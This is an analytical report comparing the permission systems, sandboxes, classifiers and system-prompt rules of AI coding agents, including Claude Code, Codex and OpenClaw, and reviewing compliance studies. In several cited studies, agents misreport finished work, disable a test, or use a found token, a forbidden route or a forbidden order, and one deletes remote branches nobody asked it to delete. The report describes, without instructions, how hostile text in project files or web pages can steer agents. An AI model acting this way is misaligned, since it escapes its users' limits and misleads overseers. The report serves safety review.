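In Claude Code 2.1.88, a sub-agent normally inherits the rules from its parent's session. If the user has allowed `git push` for the session, a sub-agent that tidies branches can run it too. The code can also give a sub-agent its own list of allowed tools, which replaces the session's rules. A sub-agent's definition can also specify a permission mode, but Liu and colleagues found that the parent's mode overrides it if the parent is in `auto`, `acceptEdits` or `bypassPermissions`. Because inheritance depends on the configuration, a reviewer should test more than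 one.

A classifier can also misjudge delegated tasks, because inside the sub-agent the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the parent writes "delete the old remote branches", the request looks authorised even though the user never said it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier assess the task before the sub-agent starts, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for. For Codex, a reviewer should check whether a sub-agent receives its parent's sandbox mode and approval policy.

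A reader also can't tell from the order of checks for one action when each check becomes active. Liu and colleagues describe a startup sequence in which Claude Code loaded extensions, then asked whether the user trusted the project, and only then began enforcing permissions. Outside researchers found two vulnerabilities caused by this sequence, both since patched, that let project code run before the user had answered. Even flawless permission rules would not have helped, because they were not yet in force.

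Non-interactive sessions need a separate check. According to Anthropic's September 2025 page, Claude Code skipped its trust question in these sessions. OpenAI states that Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, depending on the setup. Restricting Codex until then is safer in principle, but a reviewer would still have to confirm that it doesn't load anything from the project before the user trusts the folder.

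### Rules in code and rules in prompts

A user can try to protect remote branches from Claude Code in at least three ways. They can write "never delete remote branches" in `CLAUDE.md` (a file of standing instructions for the agent), type it during the conversation, or add a deny rule.

Liu and colleagues found that the harness passes the text of `CLAUDE.md` to the model as part of the conversation, so the model may not follow it. An instruction typed in auto mode gives some extra protection because the classifier also reads it and treats it as a reason to block, but that protection can disappear if a summary drops the message. A deny rule doesn't depend on the model or the classifier, and Anthropic recommends one for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

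A reviewer can work out from a rule in code what will happen to a particular command, then confirm it with a simple test. They can't predict from the text of a prompt whether the model will obey it, and a single successful test shows little because the model might disobey on the next attempt. A rule in code is therefore stronger evidence that a limit exists, though a prompt is still evidence of the behaviour the developer asked for.

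A feature can also switch between the two kinds of rule depending on the session. Claude Code's plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. In an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, the harness only instructs the model not to edit, and if the model attempts an edit anyway, the harness runs it without asking the user. Someone who tested plan mode in an ordinary session and reported that it "blocks edits" would be wrong about sessions where bypass mode is available.

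Code has limits too, because a deny rule applies only to commands that it matches. For example, Anthropic warns that its built-in check for deletions of important folders can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox. When a harness uses a classifier, code can ensure that a request reaches it, but the decision still comes from a model. OpenAI calls its automatic reviewer "not a deterministic security guarantee".

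### Why layers may fail together

Liu and colleagues list seven "independent" safety layers in Claude Code and say that any one of them can block a request. That number overstates the protection against a particular action. One of the seven is that Claude Code does not restore temporary permissions when a user resumes an old session, which is irrelevant to a deletion in a new session. Hooks and the sandbox count only if someone has set them up. Also, in the decision order that Anthropic published in November, the first matching step determines the outcome, so a deletion that matches an allow rule normally never reaches the classifier.

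Even the layers that do apply may not be independent. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of harmful actions. It is tempting to multiply the figures and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, the first will miss 100 out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, the second will miss about 10 of those 100, so 1% of the harmful actions get through. But if both checks tend to miss the same kinds of action, the second might miss 60 of the 100, and 6% get through.

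Several checks can fail for the same reason, such as pressure to keep the product fast. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Code replaced a detailed check with one general question to the user because the detailed check made the interface freeze. The rule was still in the code, but the harness did not fully apply it in such cases, and the remaining protection was a user who might not read the question carefully.

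The reviewer and the agent it reviews may also share a model. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent trying to finish its task may treat approval as an obstacle. Separating the roles helps with this, but the reviewer is itself a Codex agent, so it may misunderstand some of the same things as the agent it reviews. Claude Code's classifier can run on a different model from the main agent, but it may fall back to the session's model if its usual one is unavailable. Anyone assessing the harness should record which models filled the two roles.

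The user's settings can also be a shared cause of failure. Someone who wants the agent to upload work may allow `git push` and also open the sandbox to the git server. The permission rule and the sandbox are separate layers in the code, but the user has opened both for the same reason, so a push that deletes a branch passes through both.

Developers can reduce this overlap. Because Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool results, one piece of hostile text is less likely to mislead both it and the main agent. A sandbox also helps because it doesn't need to interpret anyone's intentions. A reviewer should check each pair of layers for a single fault or setting that would disable both. If there is an obvious one, the pair deserves less credit than two separate safeguards.

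### How defaults date a finding

The branch deletion also shows how quickly a correct finding can become outdated. The table applies to an interactive terminal session where no rule matches and the starting mode hasn't been changed.

| Date | Default mode in Claude Code | Who decides on the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Manual | The user |
| Late September 2026 | Auto on Pro, Max and Team plans; Manual on Enterprise plans, API keys and cloud providers | The classifier or the user, depending on the account |
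| Late November 2026, from version 2.1.283 | Auto on every plan and provider | The classifier |

In March, Anthropic described its defaults as "purposefully conservative" because every file change and shell command needed approval. A reviewer who read version 2.1.88 could correctly write that Claude Code asks the user before it runs a shell command. By November, that was false for most new interactive sessions because a model now did this check instead of the user. Anthropic defended the change with its own comparison of auto mode and manual review.

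The November default has exceptions. Sessions still start in Manual mode if auto mode is unavailable or if the organisation has Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. According to Anthropic's September documentation, a user's first session after installing Claude Code could start in Manual mode because the program had not yet received its feature flags. A reviewer who ran only one test, just after installing the program, might have reported the wrong default for later sessions.

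The classifier's instructions have changed too. Anthropic's post on auto mode, written when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, lists pushing directly to the main branch among the actions to block. In the November documentation, the classifier allows pushes to any branch of the current repository by default, with some exceptions. The documentation does not mention deleting remote branches, although a rule against deleting resources the agent did not create probably covers it. A reviewer can print the full current rules with the command `claude auto-mode defaults` and should keep a copy with the finding.

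The response to repeated refusals has also changed. In the earlier post, Claude Code stopped a non-interactive run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. In the November documentation, the refused action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

The main defaults in Codex appear to have changed less over the same period. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* from March 2026 describes a sandbox with no network access. In September, OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, still listed the workspace sandbox, approval on request and the user as reviewer. Some options did change. The June documentation includes an approval policy called "untrusted", which asked before any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox, but *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that OpenAI retired it on 20 August. If so, readers who follow a review that recommends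 it now would get an error.

A finding about permissions should give the version, plan, interface, permission mode and any settings the reviewer changed. For example, another person can check the claim "Claude Code 2.1.88, in Manual mode with no matching rule, asks the user before deleting a remote branch" if the reviewer also records whether the early classifier was on.

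## Reading the system prompt

Developers write system prompts in ordinary language, so reviewers often find them easier to read than permission code, but they are also easier to overinterpret. A safety instruction in a prompt is good evidence that, when the developer released that version, someone there thought the behaviour was worth addressing. For example, a developer that tells its agent not to overwrite shared work has at least considered that the agent might do so.

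An instruction in a system prompt doesn't show that the model obeys it. It also doesn't show that the developer relies on the prompt alone, because code may enforce the same limit. If a prompt has no instruction about a danger, the developer may still guard against it in code or in the model's training.

### What particular passages support

Most coding agents use git, where a commit records a set of changes in a project's history. Barbaste and colleagues quote this line from Claude Code's prompt: "NEVER commit changes unless the user explicitly asks you to". Zheng and colleagues, who extracted prompts from a version running on Claude Opus 4.5, found further rules for the sub-agent that runs shell commands. Anthropic told it not to change git's configuration, skip the checks that git runs around a commit, run destructive commands without an explicit request, or force-push to the main branch,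 which can overwrite other people's work.

These rules show that Anthropic had identified specific ways an agent could damage a repository. The last rule also covers the remote branch deletion that the previous section traced through the permission code. But the model would still have to decide whether "clean up old branches" is an explicit request to delete the remote ones, and the agent in that example got this wrong.

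Barbaste and colleagues report that none of the eleven prompts they read permits an agent to push commits or rewrite git history on its own initiative. This is weaker than it sounds, because a prompt that never mentions git doesn't permit these actions either. The prompt of Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, is only 30 or 40 lines long and leaves almost all such policy to the user's files.

Claude Code also has a sub-agent for exploring code, which is told in its prompt that creating, modifying or deleting files is "STRICTLY PROHIBITED". Zheng and colleagues describe this as defence in depth through "capability separation". The prompt alone doesn't support that description, because an agent that has been told not to edit files may still be able to. A reviewer would need to check in the code whether the sub-agent has any editing tools, and whether its shell commands can write to disk. Barbaste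 and colleagues did find such a limit in the code of Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, which can write only to the plan file when it is in plan mode.

Zheng and colleagues also found a policy on security work in Claude Code's main prompt. It supports authorised security testing and "capture the flag" contests, in which people break into practice systems. It rejects destructive techniques, attacks that overload a service, and tampering with software that other people depend on. Anthropic evidently expected both kinds of request and decided which ones the model should help with. The passage doesn't show how well the model can tell them apart. This is difficult because the model usually can't verify that a test is authorised.

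Barbaste and colleagues, however, report that none of the eleven prompts they studied, including Claude Code's, contains explicit language about refusing harmful requests. That is hard to reconcile with the passage Zheng and colleagues found. Anthropic may have changed the prompt between versions, or the two teams may have classified the same text differently. A reviewer should search the relevant version before repeating either claim. Barbaste and colleagues think developers rely on the model's training and the model provider's checks to handle misuse, not that they ignored it. That seems likely, but only tests of the model could confirm it.

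A prompt can describe a safeguard that doesn't exist. In OpenCode, an open-source agent, the editing tool's description includes a warning that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no code in the tool that tracks which files the model has read. The warning may still encourage the model to read files before editing them, but it isn't evidence that the tool checks whether the model has done so.

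### Who receives the instruction

Developers often send different instructions to different users and models. Claude Code's source includes an instruction never to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. According to Barbaste and colleagues, that instruction goes to Anthropic's internal builds first, so finding it in the source doesn't show that customers' agents received it.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, sends some of its instructions on tool use to GPT, Gemini and Grok models but never to Claude. Comments in the code cite failures the developers had seen in particular models. Such comments are unusually good evidence of why a rule exists. The developers may have left a rule out of Claude's prompt because they hadn't seen Claude make the mistake it addresses, so a reviewer shouldn't take a missing rule as a sign of carelessness.

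Hermes also combines a prompt instruction with a check in code. The prompt tells the model not to invent output. If the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the change works, the harness rejects the agent's final answer and makes it continue. A reviewer who read only the prompt would miss this check, which is the stronger safeguard.

### One rules file, four agents

Researchers ran several experiments in 2026 on whether agents obey written rules. Most tested context files, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. A developer's system prompt reaches the model by a different route, so the results apply to it only roughly.

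Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave one 278-word rules file to Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). Each agent worked with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rules. Dhuri built small software projects for the agents to work on and graded their work with hidden tests. Claude Code attempted 20 projects, and the analysis compared 12 for each of the others. Dhuri turned off the permission prompts to keep them from affecting the results, and archived the hypotheses and analysis code before the run began.

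The largest effect came from Codex, which followed one rule too strictly. The rules file told agents to require an idempotency key (a code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice) wherever a request might be retried, and also to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex added the key even where the task hadn't mentioned one. It scored 99.0% on the hidden tests with no file, 100% with the neutral file and 67.7% with the rules file, so the drop came from the rules, not from having an extra file to read. No other agent's score changed by as much as 2.5 points.

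In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. It had written its own tests, which passed. Dhuri accepts that Codex's interpretation was defensible and that the hidden tests reflect a different one. One of the four agents that read this file understood it differently from the others, so a rule that seems obvious to a reviewer may not be obvious to every agent.

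Dhuri also gave three of the agents tasks that might lead them to do something forbidden, such as using an off-limits route into a service or running a destructive administrator command. For most of these tasks, a gate (a filter in code) blocked forbidden requests and logged them. The agents made forbidden requests in 5 of the 90 steps run with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five requests came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them all.

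The study is good evidence that a gate stops the requests on its list, but its figures can't show whether the rules file made the agents safer. Because of a script error, the gate was always active in both the runs with the rules file and the runs with no file, so Dhuri never measured what those agents would have done without the gate. There were also only 15 runs per condition for each kind of boundary, too few to settle the question. One result does suggest that the file helped. In all five runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt.

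### How wording and the model affect obedience

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a single harmless rule on 86 programming tasks. The agent had to put a particular comment under every Python function it added or changed. The researchers worded the rule in four ways and ran each task three times with each wording. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule for every function in a session.

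| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| "If you add or modify..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| "Never add or modify... without" | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in a harness called qwen-code. With the "never" wording, Opus 5 followed the rule about four times as often as Sonnet 5 in the same harness. A reviewer therefore can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with another, even if the developer changes nothing else.

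Sonnet 5's 17.3% may not apply to safety rules such as "never force-push", even though many of them also begin with "never", because this rule required the agent to add something. Tsuchida and colleagues also tried only one sentence for each style, so the choice of sentence may explain part of the difference.

Agents' obedience in real projects also varies a lot. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used automatically generated scripts to check whether 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in 268 projects followed the instructions in each project's context file. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit checked and 37.3% in none.

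That average is a poor guide to safety rules. The scripts could assess only 18 security instructions, and half of all the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits. When the researchers checked a sample of the scripts by hand, only 71.3% tested their instruction correctly. The study also didn't test agents without the context files, so the agents might have done some of what the instructions asked anyway.

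### Many rules and long sessions

A system prompt contains many rules, and an agent that follows each of them most of the time may still break at least one in most tasks. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight models from late 2025 in three harnesses. Its 217 tasks had an average of about 33 yes-or-no checks each, based on the system prompt, the user's request, project files and other instructions. The models passed 80% to 86% of the checks but passed every check in only 10% to 28% of tasks.

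The gap could have been even larger. If a model passes each of 33 checks 86% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will pass all of them in fewer than 1% of tasks:

0.86³³ ≈ 0.007

The best model scored 28%, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. In a safety review, it is useful to know which rules a model breaks and when, and an average over all rules doesn't show this.

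Ding and colleagues also tested conflicting instructions. When the system prompt contradicted the user, the models followed the system prompt in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these conflicts were about things like emoji use, where following the user may be reasonable, so these figures don't measure how often models break safety rules. When the system prompt contradicted the project's documentation, the models followed the system prompt in 61% to 94% of cases. Experiments on context files may therefore underestimate how well models obey a developer's own prompt.

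Agents can become less likely to follow instructions as a session gets longer. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote in a session. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance (odds of 4 to 1) would be at about 69% (2.2 to 1) after ten more functions. This is only a rough illustration, since the decline wasn't steady and appeared in two of the three tasks tested. The study found no detectable effect from the size of the file, the position of the rule or the other features of file structure it varied. Ding and colleagues also found that most models did worse in longer interactions, although Claude Opus 4.5 did not. A reviewer who tests a prompt with one short request could therefore overestimate how well the agent follows it.

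### What the rule asks the agent to give up

Agents seem more likely to follow a rule when they can still finish the task. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on open-source projects that had policies on contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The 347 runs included 248 violations, 242 of them in runs where the agent never opened the file.

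The researchers then quoted the relevant rule to the agents. Where the rule required them to disclose the use of AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 77% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Where the project banned AI contributions, the agents should have refused the task, but GPT-5.5 refused in only 10% of runs and the other three agents never refused. The samples were small, and a result of 0 in 30 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 11.6%, but the difference between the two kinds of rule is still large. A reviewer should give less credit to an instruction that requires the agent to stop than to one it can satisfy by adding a line of text.

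Cost can also affect whether a model follows a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), one of the few studies to put the rule in the system prompt itself, reports on twelve models acting as purchasing assistants for a company. An environmental regulation applied to large purchases, and suppliers that met it charged nearly twice as much as those that didn't. Compliance differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording was less like a command.

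The newest models do better when the danger is obvious. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed at least 93% of tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct. Most of their failures came from deciding that a rule didn't matter in that case. Claude Opus three times approved a teammate's request to switch off a faulty software test, although its instructions forbade any change to the tests. It always refused when switching off a check could have hurt someone.

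A medical task in the same study shows the risk of leaving that decision to the model. A surgeon asked the model to shock a patient while a guide wire was still in the patient's vein. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all refused. But in 89% of their runs, they then ordered someone to pull the wire out so that they could give the shock, although the team's protocol also forbade them to give that order. A developer who needs a rule to hold even when the model judges that breaking it is harmless should not rely on the prompt alone.

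### Whether code could enforce the rule

Some rules are hard to enforce in code. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely it had to match. A user can block the command `npm publish`, which releases a software package, with a deny rule. But no built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can check commands and file locations but not the content of a commit.

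Yan counted only controls that users can set without writing code, whereas a developer can write its own controls in code. The method also found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules in the files. Even so, the result suggests that when a safety instruction in a prompt names a particular command, a reviewer can reasonably ask why no permission rule backs it up. If the instruction instead depends on the meaning of a request or the contents of a file, the developer may have had to choose between an instruction, a classifier and a custom check.

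Where code can enforce a rule, it usually should. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without checks in code broke rules that code could have enforced in 20% to 78% of runs. Adding the checks prevented those violations, and the agents completed their tasks at least as well as before. The models tested included GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current models probably break such rules less often. The advantage of code is less likely to become outdated, because a check that blocks an action works the same way whichever model proposed it.

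### When a rule leaves the prompt

Barbaste and colleagues compared prompts from April and July 2026 and found that some developers had removed safety instructions. Mistral deleted a "Never Commit" rule from Vibe's prompt and began telling the agent how to make commits. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.2 in Codex forbade commits without a request, but its prompt for the GPT-5.6 models doesn't mention commits. OpenAI also dropped instructions against fixing unrelated bugs.

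Barbaste and colleagues conclude that developers are moving policy from prompts into configuration, where the harness can enforce it. Other findings in their study are good evidence for this. Codex now lets an organisation set limits that users and projects can't loosen, and Mistral Vibe now enforces its plan mode restriction in code instead of relying on the prompt. A developer can therefore shorten its prompt while making its policy stricter.

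However, the Codex commit rule is a poor example of the trend. In one passage, Barbaste and colleagues write that a feature flag called `codex_git_commit` had replaced the rule. In a more detailed passage, they explain that the flag controlled how Codex credited itself in commits, and that OpenAI had stopped using it by July. By that account, OpenAI removed the rule from the prompt, and the flag did not replace it.

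Codex users may still have some protection. The default sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only, and a commit has to write to that folder, so the agent would need permission to make the commit outside the sandbox. That doesn't show that OpenAI removed the instruction because of the sandbox.

When an instruction disappears, a reviewer should look for a replacement in the code and settings, then test whether the model still behaves as the old rule required. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that models have absorbed some of these norms in training. This is plausible, but they didn't run the models to check. The developer may also have decided to allow the behaviour. Mistral's changelog describes its change as "Loosened the no-git-commit constraint", so in that case the policy changed.

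The reviewer also has to be sure that the prompt is still in use. OpenAI now sends Codex its prompts from a server and can change them without releasing a new version. Barbaste and colleagues found older prompt files in the Codex repository that no code used. A reviewer who quoted one of those files could be describing instructions that no current user receives.

### Explaining behaviour from the prompt

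Reviewers sometimes search the prompt for a line that would explain a strange behaviour. When Willison did this for Grok's antisemitic posts, the published prompt did not contain the text that xAI later blamed.

Even a complete prompt can mislead readers about what causes a model's behaviour. A developer may add an instruction to suppress a habit the model acquired in training, so the instruction is a response to the behaviour rather than its cause. The best check is to run the same tasks several times with and without the instruction, keeping everything else the same. Outsiders can often do this with an open-source harness. They usually can't with a closed product, so they should present the instruction as a possible explanation until the developer confirms it.

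## Comparing harnesses from different developers

Before concluding that Mistral is careless because Mistral Vibe has no sandbox, a reviewer needs to know how many similar harnesses have one and what the others do instead. Barbaste and colleagues found that six of their eleven harnesses, including Mistral Vibe, have no operating-system isolation of their own. A missing sandbox is therefore ordinary in this group and weak evidence about Mistral in particular. A common safeguard is equally weak evidence about its developer. For example, nine of the eleven harnesses let users add hooks.

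### Eleven harnesses side by side

Barbaste and colleagues chose harnesses that differ in design, maturity and market position. Four come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which sell their own models. The other seven are open source and range from mini-SWE-agent, a tiny research harness, to Hermes, which has about 642,000 lines of code. The study excludes popular closed products such as Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. "Six of eleven" therefore describes these harnesses and isn't an estimate for coding agents in general.

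The researchers examined one release of each harness and compared them all on the seven subsystems described earlier. The table covers isolation and approval. "Not stated" means the study gives no explicit default. It gives none for Codex either, so the Codex entry comes from OpenAI's documentation. The Claude Code entries are based on the March 2026 snapshot, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default.

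| Harness and version | Isolation | Approval method | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 0.144.1 | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Rules, hooks, and a user or reviewer model | Sandbox on; asks before exceeding it |
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | Built-in sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Four approval modes, with a policy for each | Asks about tool calls |
| Claude Code (March snapshot) | Optional sandbox | Rules, hooks, classifier, user | Asks the user |
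| OpenHands 1.34.0 | Containers or remote machines | Risk analysers and a confirmation policy | Not stated |
| mini-SWE-agent 2.4.5 | Optional containers or Linux sandbox | Optional confirmation | No approval; limits on steps and cost |
| Hermes 0.18.2 | None of its own; can use outside containers | Lists of dangerous commands, optional model check | Not stated |
| Mistral Vibe 2.19.1 | None | Rules for tools, commands and files | Asks, except for read-only commands and anything a rule allows |
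| OpenCode 1.17.18 | None | Rules applied to the parsed command | Allows most actions inside the project |
| Pi 0.80.6 | None; users can add an extension | No approval of actions | Runs without asking |
| Aider 0.86.3.dev | None | User confirmation | Not stated |
| OpenClaw 2026.6.11 | None, or optional and off (accounts differ) | Access roles, and approval for some actions | Not stated |

Deleting remote branches, the example an earlier section followed through Claude Code and Codex, shows how much these defaults differ. Mistral Vibe would probably ask the user first, because deleting a branch is not a read-only command. Pi would run it. OpenCode would probably run it too, since by default it asks only when the agent accesses files outside the project or files that usually hold secrets, or when the agent is stuck repeating itself. All three have "None" in the isolation column, so that column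 alone would be a poor way to rank them. These are predictions from the study's descriptions, and a reviewer can easily check them with a test repository.

### Who counts as having no isolation

The six harnesses without isolation of their own are Aider, Hermes, Mistral Vibe, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Pi. The number depends on the counting rule. Barbaste and colleagues count mini-SWE-agent as having isolation because a user can run its commands in a container. Hermes offers the same option, but they include it in the six because it has no isolation code and relies on outside software instead. Liu and colleagues report that OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, off by default, but the eleven-harness study lists none.

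If a built-in container option counts as isolation, the count falls from six to four. If isolation has to be on by default, Claude Code also fails, because its sandbox is optional. Either rule is reasonable, but a reviewer has to state which one they used and apply it to every harness.

A second study covers some of the same ground. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, classified thirteen open-source coding harnesses along twelve dimensions, one of which was where the agent's commands run. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) has since adopted these dimensions for its own comparison. The thirteen divide as follows:

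| How the harness contains commands | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex |
| Separate process for each command | mini-SWE-agent |
| Saved copies of the files, for undoing changes | Cline |
| File changes held in memory, not written to disk | Moatless Tools |
| No isolation | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
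| Not applicable | Agentless |

The purpose of a harness explains much of this pattern. Seven of the thirteen are built mainly to solve benchmark tasks unattended, and five of those use Docker. Another five are interactive developer tools, of which only Codex has an operating-system sandbox. Rombaut concludes that harnesses for unattended benchmarks have settled on containers, while interactive ones have no common standard. Reviewers should therefore compare an interactive agent with other interactive agents. It would look unusually lax next to the benchmark group, even though a person is normally present to approve its actions.

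A harness may lack a safeguard because it doesn't have the risk that the safeguard addresses. In Agentless, for example, the model never runs commands. It writes text that ordinary code turns into a patch, so there are no commands from the model to isolate.

The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI. Rombaut lists no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe a sandbox for three operating systems, which they had already recorded in their April edition. Both studies examined the code in or before April, so a change between versions is unlikely to explain the difference. Rombaut may have missed the sandbox, or left it out because users have to turn it on.

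Errors like this are normal in studies that cover so much code. Rombaut, who worked alone with help from AI coding tools, later rechecked 296 claims against the source code and corrected 19, mostly for wrong line numbers. Barbaste and colleagues found that their April edition had named the wrong language for Codex's permission rules. When a judgment about a developer depends on one cell of a comparison table, the reviewer should check that cell against the code.

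### Reasons for leaving isolation out

The studies offer several explanations for a missing sandbox, and some are better than others.

One assumption is that the user is trusted and present. Rombaut describes Aider as relying on a person who chooses the files and reviews the changes, and Liu and colleagues say it relies mainly on git to undo mistakes. Barbaste and colleagues consider Aider's light safeguards defensible for trusted users but too weak for automated or company-wide use. That seems fair, though trusting the user doesn't make the agent reliable, and git's ability to restore damaged files doesn't help once the agent has sent data to a server.

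Hermes relies on containers, which is sound as long as the user picks one. It can also run commands directly on the user's computer, with no limits at the operating system level. A reviewer who accepts an optional container as a substitute for a sandbox should find out how many users run Hermes in one, or at least which option the installer selects.

Some developers have focused on other threats. Hermes scans the project's instruction files for signs of hostile instructions and refuses to load files that match. It also scans skills, which are packages of instructions that users can install. OpenCode analyses the structure of each command, so a user who chooses "always allow" for `git commit` doesn't also allow `git push`. Barbaste and colleagues describe these as the areas where the two projects used their limited resources for safety. The code confirms that the work was done, but not that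 anyone weighed it against building a sandbox.

Pi is different because its developers explain why they left out a built-in sandbox. They argue in their security documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Their concern is reasonable, since people do misread the statement that Claude Code has a sandbox. Pi also supports extensions that add real isolation. But avoiding a misleading label doesn't reduce the damage Pi can do on a computer without such an extension. A reviewer can credit the developers with being open about the risk and still report that Pi's default is permissive.

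### Why size and number of checks mislead

Barbaste and colleagues now call sandboxing a choice, having withdrawn their earlier claim that large harnesses tend to acquire sandboxes. They based that claim on their April edition, in which the two largest harnesses, Codex and Gemini CLI, were also the two with sandboxes for all three operating systems. In July they added Hermes (about 642,000 lines) and OpenCode (about 578,000 lines), which have no sandbox although they are similar in size to Codex and Gemini CLI in April.

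Much of the code in a large harness has nothing to do with safety. About three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test code is for interfaces such as its terminal, web and desktop apps. Codex grew from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million between April and July, partly because OpenAI added plug-ins and voice features. A reviewer therefore can't infer a serious effort on safety from a large codebase, even though a sandbox takes a lot of code to build.

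Counting checks is also a poor way to compare harnesses. Hermes has a list of 47 patterns for dangerous commands, and a list of 12 that it blocks even when the user has turned approvals off. If the user runs Hermes in a container, it skips the check for dangerous commands, unless the container has access to a folder on the user's computer. A reviewer who counted active checks would score the container session lower, even though a mistake there will usually do less harm.

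Checks also differ in what they depend on. OpenHands has four risk analysers and acts on the highest risk rating among them. If one breaks, OpenHands treats the action as high risk. This design is careful, but one of the four analysers only records the agent's own rating of the action's risk. An agent that has misunderstood the task may well underrate the risk, so this analyser adds less than the two that apply fixed rules to the command.

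A more informative way to compare harnesses is to give each one the same harmful action and record what stops it. AutoCodeRover would do well on many such tests despite having almost no permission logic, because the model that searches the code has eight tools, all read-only.

### A messaging assistant and a coding agent

OpenClaw connects an AI assistant to about two dozen messaging services, including WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. Liu and colleagues compared it with Claude Code to see how a product's purpose changes its safeguards.

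Claude Code normally runs on a developer's computer. It treats the developer as trusted and the model as untrusted, so it checks the model's actions one at a time. OpenClaw receives messages from outside, and a stranger who could send it instructions might gain access to its owner's files and accounts. Its safeguards therefore start by restricting who can contact it. Senders must pair with the assistant using a code or be on a list of approved people, and programs that connect to OpenClaw must authenticate. Lists of allowed and denied tools then limit what each agent can do, but no central classifier checks its actions.

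A fair comparison has to consider these different risks before criticising OpenClaw for lacking Claude Code's classifier, or Claude Code for lacking a list of approved senders. Their different purposes don't make them equally safe for every task, however. If an approved colleague sent OpenClaw the message "clean up old branches", checking the sender's identity would not prevent it from deleting the wrong ones. An approved sender could also forward a web page containing hostile instructions. In both cases, protection has to come from the tool lists, the optional sandbox, or the approval step that Barbaste and colleagues found for browser and plug-in actions.

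OpenClaw's documentation states that the harness does not support isolation between hostile users who share one installation. If a company gave one installation to people who don't trust each other, and one of them read another's data, the company would bear much of the responsibility.

The two kinds of product can also work together. OpenClaw can pass a coding task to Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI, so OpenClaw's sender checks and the coding agent's action checks may both apply. A reviewer needs to know which permission mode the coding agent starts in, because there may be nobody at the screen to answer a permission prompt.

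### Frameworks and finished products

An agent framework, such as LangChain or CrewAI, is a library that programmers use to build their own agents. A harness like Claude Code is a finished product that people install and run. A framework leaves many safeguards to whoever builds on it. De Macedo requires a harness to have a control outside the model, but a framework can meet its purpose without one if its maker expects the builder to supply it.

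Rombaut excluded general-purpose frameworks from the thirteen. Barbaste and colleagues searched the code and dependency lists of their eleven harnesses and found that none uses such a framework to run its agent. Even Google's Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's frameworks. A popular framework's defaults are therefore not evidence about these eleven products, and a company's framework can be weak evidence about the product that company sells.

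Companies now also offer finished harnesses as libraries, so the two categories overlap. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK gives programmers the tools, loop and hooks of Claude Code, and OpenAI has a similar library for Codex. OpenHands has also reorganised itself as a library, and it lets the builder choose whether to confirm every action, only risky ones, or none. If a company builds a customer-service agent on OpenHands and chooses "none", that choice is much weaker evidence about the OpenHands developers than about the company, because the developers also supplied the stricter options.

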